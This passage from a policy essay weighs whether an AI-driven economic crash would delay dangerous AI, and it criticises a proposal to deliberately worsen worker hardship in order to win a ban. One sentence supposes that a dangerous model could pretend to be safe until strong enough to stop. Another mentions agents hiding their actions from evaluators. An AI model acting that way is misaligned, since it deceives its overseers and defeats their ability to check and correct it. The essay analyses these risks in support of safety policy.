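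A slump caused by AI displacing workers would affect opinion differently. A claims handler who has lost her job to AI already believes it is powerful. She may not believe it could escape human control, but campaigners would find it easier to convince her than to convince an investor who had just lost money on overpriced software.

### Governments in a depression

A deep slump could weaken the governments that would have to deal with dangerous AI. Ministers would spend their time on unemployment and failing banks, and tax receipts would fall. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, said in the interview that TNW reports that the American and British institutes that test AI models were already having trouble keeping staff.

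But a slump might help these institutes recruit, because engineers laid off by AI companies would be more willing to accept a government salary. Governments can also become more capable in a depression. In the 1930s, Congress created the agencies that still insure American bank deposits and regulate the stock market.

Economic disruption can also help authoritarians gain power, as it did in Germany. The Nazi party won 2.6 percent of the vote in 1928 and 37 percent in July 1932, when close to a third of workers were unemployed. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that rapid job losses caused by AI could have the same effect, which would make it harder for countries to agree on limits on AI. They also warn that nuclear powers could go to war, and that unemployed experts might be willing to help someone use AI for an attack.

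A mild recession probably wouldn't have these effects. Both the political risk and the pressure to restrict AI grow with unemployment, so a slump deep enough to produce a ban might also bring in a government that couldn't be trusted to enforce it.

### Catching up when investment returns

Some of the time gained in a crash could disappear afterwards. Suppose compute and algorithmic efficiency both normally triple each year, so effective compute grows ninefold. A crash freezes compute for two years while efficiency keeps tripling. In the third year investors return, and developers increase their compute 27-fold, to the level it would have reached without the crash. Efficiency triples again, so effective compute grows 81-fold in that year:

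ln 81 / ln 9 = 2 years

Developers make two years of normal progress in one year, which erases the delay. After two quiet years, safety researchers and regulators see new models arrive that year twice as fast as they are used to.

A 27-fold increase is an extreme case, because chipmakers cut production when orders fall. If developers increased compute ninefold instead, they would make 18 months of progress in that year and remain six months behind.

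Better algorithms could cause a jump even without new chips. Ellen worries about researchers who keep working after a crash. They would have cheap computing for at least three years, until the chips wore out, and no pressure to release products. If they had also decided that larger language models were a dead end, they might invent a design that needs much less compute. Suppose half of all chips are idle and someone finds a method that is ten times as efficient. Using every chip with the new method would raise effective compute 20-fold, equivalent to about 16 months of normal progress.

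This isn't the most likely result, since researchers who lost their funding would also run fewer experiments. But it is possible, so a quiet period after a crash would not prove that the danger had passed.

### Using anger over jobs to win a ban

In "Automation and Its Discontents", Sterri and Skjelbred propose using economic disruption deliberately. They start from an argument in *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) that humanity may need a lasting ban on research into more powerful AI. People are unlikely to support a ban until AI has visibly done harm, so safety work that prevents small accidents may make a ban less likely. *AI Survival Stories* suggests that safety advocates should instead be ready to use an accident, when one happens, to campaign for a ban.

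Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that accidents would make AI safer. A company could describe a small one as a fault it had since fixed, and a very large one might come too late. There might be no accident, because a dangerous model could pretend to be safe until it was strong enough to stop. They also think relying on accidents may be morally wrong, since it seems to accept more harm to people now for an uncertain benefit later. Cappelen and colleagues replied that they had never proposed causing accidents, only putting more effort into using those that happen.

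Sterri and Skjelbred would instead use job losses to build support for an international ban on frontier AI research. No company can pass off millions of lost jobs as a technical fault. They think that if AI replaced workers quickly in many countries, unions and small businesses facing ruin could unite to demand that governments sign and enforce the ban. These groups would be trying to save jobs, but the ban would also protect people from losing control of AI. It could be temporary, to give safety researchers time.

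Sterri and Skjelbred's most controversial suggestion is that safety advocates might first have to support faster automation and oppose measures that protect workers from it, including job protections, taxes on AI use and a basic income. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write. They think speeding up AI adoption could be the right policy for a considerable time, because businesses have adopted it slowly so far.

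### Does hardship make people organize?

Compensation can persuade workers to accept automation, as the West Coast dockworkers' deal of 1960 showed. If governments offered displaced office workers similar terms, many would probably agree and lose interest in a ban.

People without compensation might not fight. Researchers who studied the Austrian village of Marienthal in the early 1930s, after its textile factory had closed, found that most of the unemployed had become resigned. They took less part in politics and borrowed fewer library books, although they had far more time to read. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves expect some workers to give up retraining because AI might take the next job too, and people who feel that helpless may not join a campaign either.

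Voters turned against data centers while unemployment was low, so political opposition doesn't require economic hardship. People who can still pay their rent have more energy and money to put into politics.

Sterri and Skjelbred argue that developers need sales to pay for more powerful models. If they are right, faster automation with AI would also bring in that money sooner.

### Is it right to let workers suffer?

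Sterri and Skjelbred admit that their strategy is "ethically dubious" but consider it better than exploiting accidents. Society usually lets companies replace workers with machines, provided they give proper notice, because automation makes almost everyone richer in the long run. They therefore see harm from automation as more acceptable than harm from accidents, and they consider deliberately using accidents closer to terrorism.

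This defense fails. An insurer that automates its claims department would save just as much if everyone it laid off found a better job the next day. Sterri and Skjelbred's strategy, however, needs laid-off workers to suffer because their suffering produces the ban, so advocates would have to prevent anyone from relieving it. Many moral philosophers think it is worse to harm people as a means to an end than as a side effect.

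The usual justification for automation also depends on its long-run benefits. Under a ban, workers who had already lost their jobs to automation would lose many of those benefits as well.

The high stakes could be used to justify the harm, but the same reasoning would justify deliberately causing accidents, which Sterri and Skjelbred reject. It also relies on guesses about the strategy's effects that could be wrong in direction as well as size. Suppose opposing a basic income raises the chance of a ban by 2 percentage points, and a ban lowers the chance of human extinction by 5 points. The strategy then lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 points, which saves an expected 8 million of the world's 8 billion lives. But if hardship brought an authoritarian government to power and so made a ban 2 points less likely, the strategy would instead cause an expected 8 million deaths.

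They consider slowing automation instead, but reject it. They doubt that a coalition would form before workers felt threatened, and a ban on using AI would still allow research to continue. When the ban ended, businesses would adopt much stronger models all at once, which could cause more unemployment than gradual adoption. These objections to a ban are reasonable, but they don't apply to supporting people who lose their jobs, since a basic income doesn't stop businesses from adopting AI.

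A milder version avoids most of the moral problem. Safety advocates could support help for displaced workers and, when anger over jobs rises anyway, campaign with unions for limits on AI research. Supporting that help might reduce some of the anger, but it would give workers more reason to trust the advocates.

### A plan that fails if people hear of it

Sterri and Skjelbred recognize that workers won't follow people who helped put them out of work. They therefore suggest that some safety advocates promote automation while others build a coalition with unions. They leave open whether the two groups could coordinate without the public finding out.

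It seems very unlikely that they could. If 50 people knew of the plan and each had a 2 percent chance of revealing it in any year, the chance of keeping it secret for three years would be about 5 percent:

0.98^(50 × 3) ≈ 0.05

Sterri and Skjelbred have also published the idea under their own names. An AI company that wanted to divide unions from safety advocates would only have to quote them. Unions might then suspect even advocates who had nothing to do with the plan. The milder version doesn't have this weakness, since its supporters could explain it openly at a union meeting.

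### Could unions win a lasting ban?

Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of labor unrest that led to a permanent ban on automating a whole field. Unrest has usually delayed automation instead. The best exception they found is in New Jersey, where an old law still bars drivers from pumping their own gasoline. They attribute the law partly to fears of automation, but it restricts how people use pumps, and engineers remain free to build better ones. A union could win the same kind of protection for insurance claims handlers without affecting frontier AI research.

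They also doubt that the movement would spread to other countries. American workers have little influence over Chinese policy, and a country that kept developing AI while others stopped could expect faster economic growth. Sterri and Skjelbred expect workers in slower-moving countries to foresee the disruption and join in. That may be true in Europe, but China doesn't allow independent unions. American workers could more realistically press their own government to negotiate with China's.

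Even a successful ban might not be well designed for safety. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that a labor movement might also want to stop safety research, for fear that it would lead to systems that replace workers. They hope unions would learn to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, so that safety could improve while AI's capabilities stood still. But unions would have a reason to make that distinction only if they cared about more than jobs.

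### Collapse compared with a planned slowdown

| | Economic collapse | Planned slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | Workers, borrowers and shareholders, many with no connection to AI | Mainly developers, their investors and people who would have benefited from better AI |
| What slows | Whatever loses its funding, possibly including safety research | Whatever the rules cover, such as the largest training runs |
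| How long it lasts | Until someone pays for research again | Until developers meet set conditions, or politicians change the rules |
| Rival countries | Slows those hit by the same crisis but binds none | Binds those that sign, if others can check |

An economic slump would be a very expensive way to delay AI development. If it put 3.4 million more Americans out of work for two years and each lost $80,000 a year, they would lose about $540 billion in pay. For a third of that, the government could pay the compute bills of five developers the size of Anthropic for two years while they stopped training new models. A planned pause would have other drawbacks, such as delayed medical advances, but a government could decide who bore them.

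An economic collapse could also slow low-risk uses of AI more than the riskiest research. A hospital might be unable to buy software that reads scans while Google continued frontier research with its advertising revenue. A law could limit research in which AI improves itself, as two bills in Congress would, and still let the hospital buy the software. But a badly written law could also fail. If it stopped developers from training large models but let them keep buying chips, progress could jump when the law expired.

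After a collapse, investors would return when they expected a profit, whether or not anyone had learned to control the models. A planned pause could last until outside evaluators had confirmed, for example, that a developer could detect agents hiding their actions. Politicians might still end the pause early, especially if the economy was weak and they wanted growth from AI.

Neither kind of slowdown would necessarily restrain rival countries. A worldwide crash would leave Chinese developers short of money too, but their government could replace it. A pause in the United States alone would not apply to China. An agreement between the two countries could bind both, and they could check compliance by inspecting advanced chips, which frontier research needs in large numbers and very few factories can make. A crisis might make such an agreement easier to reach, because both sides would give up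 less by stopping if the race had become too expensive to be worth winning, but they would have to sign it before funding recovered.
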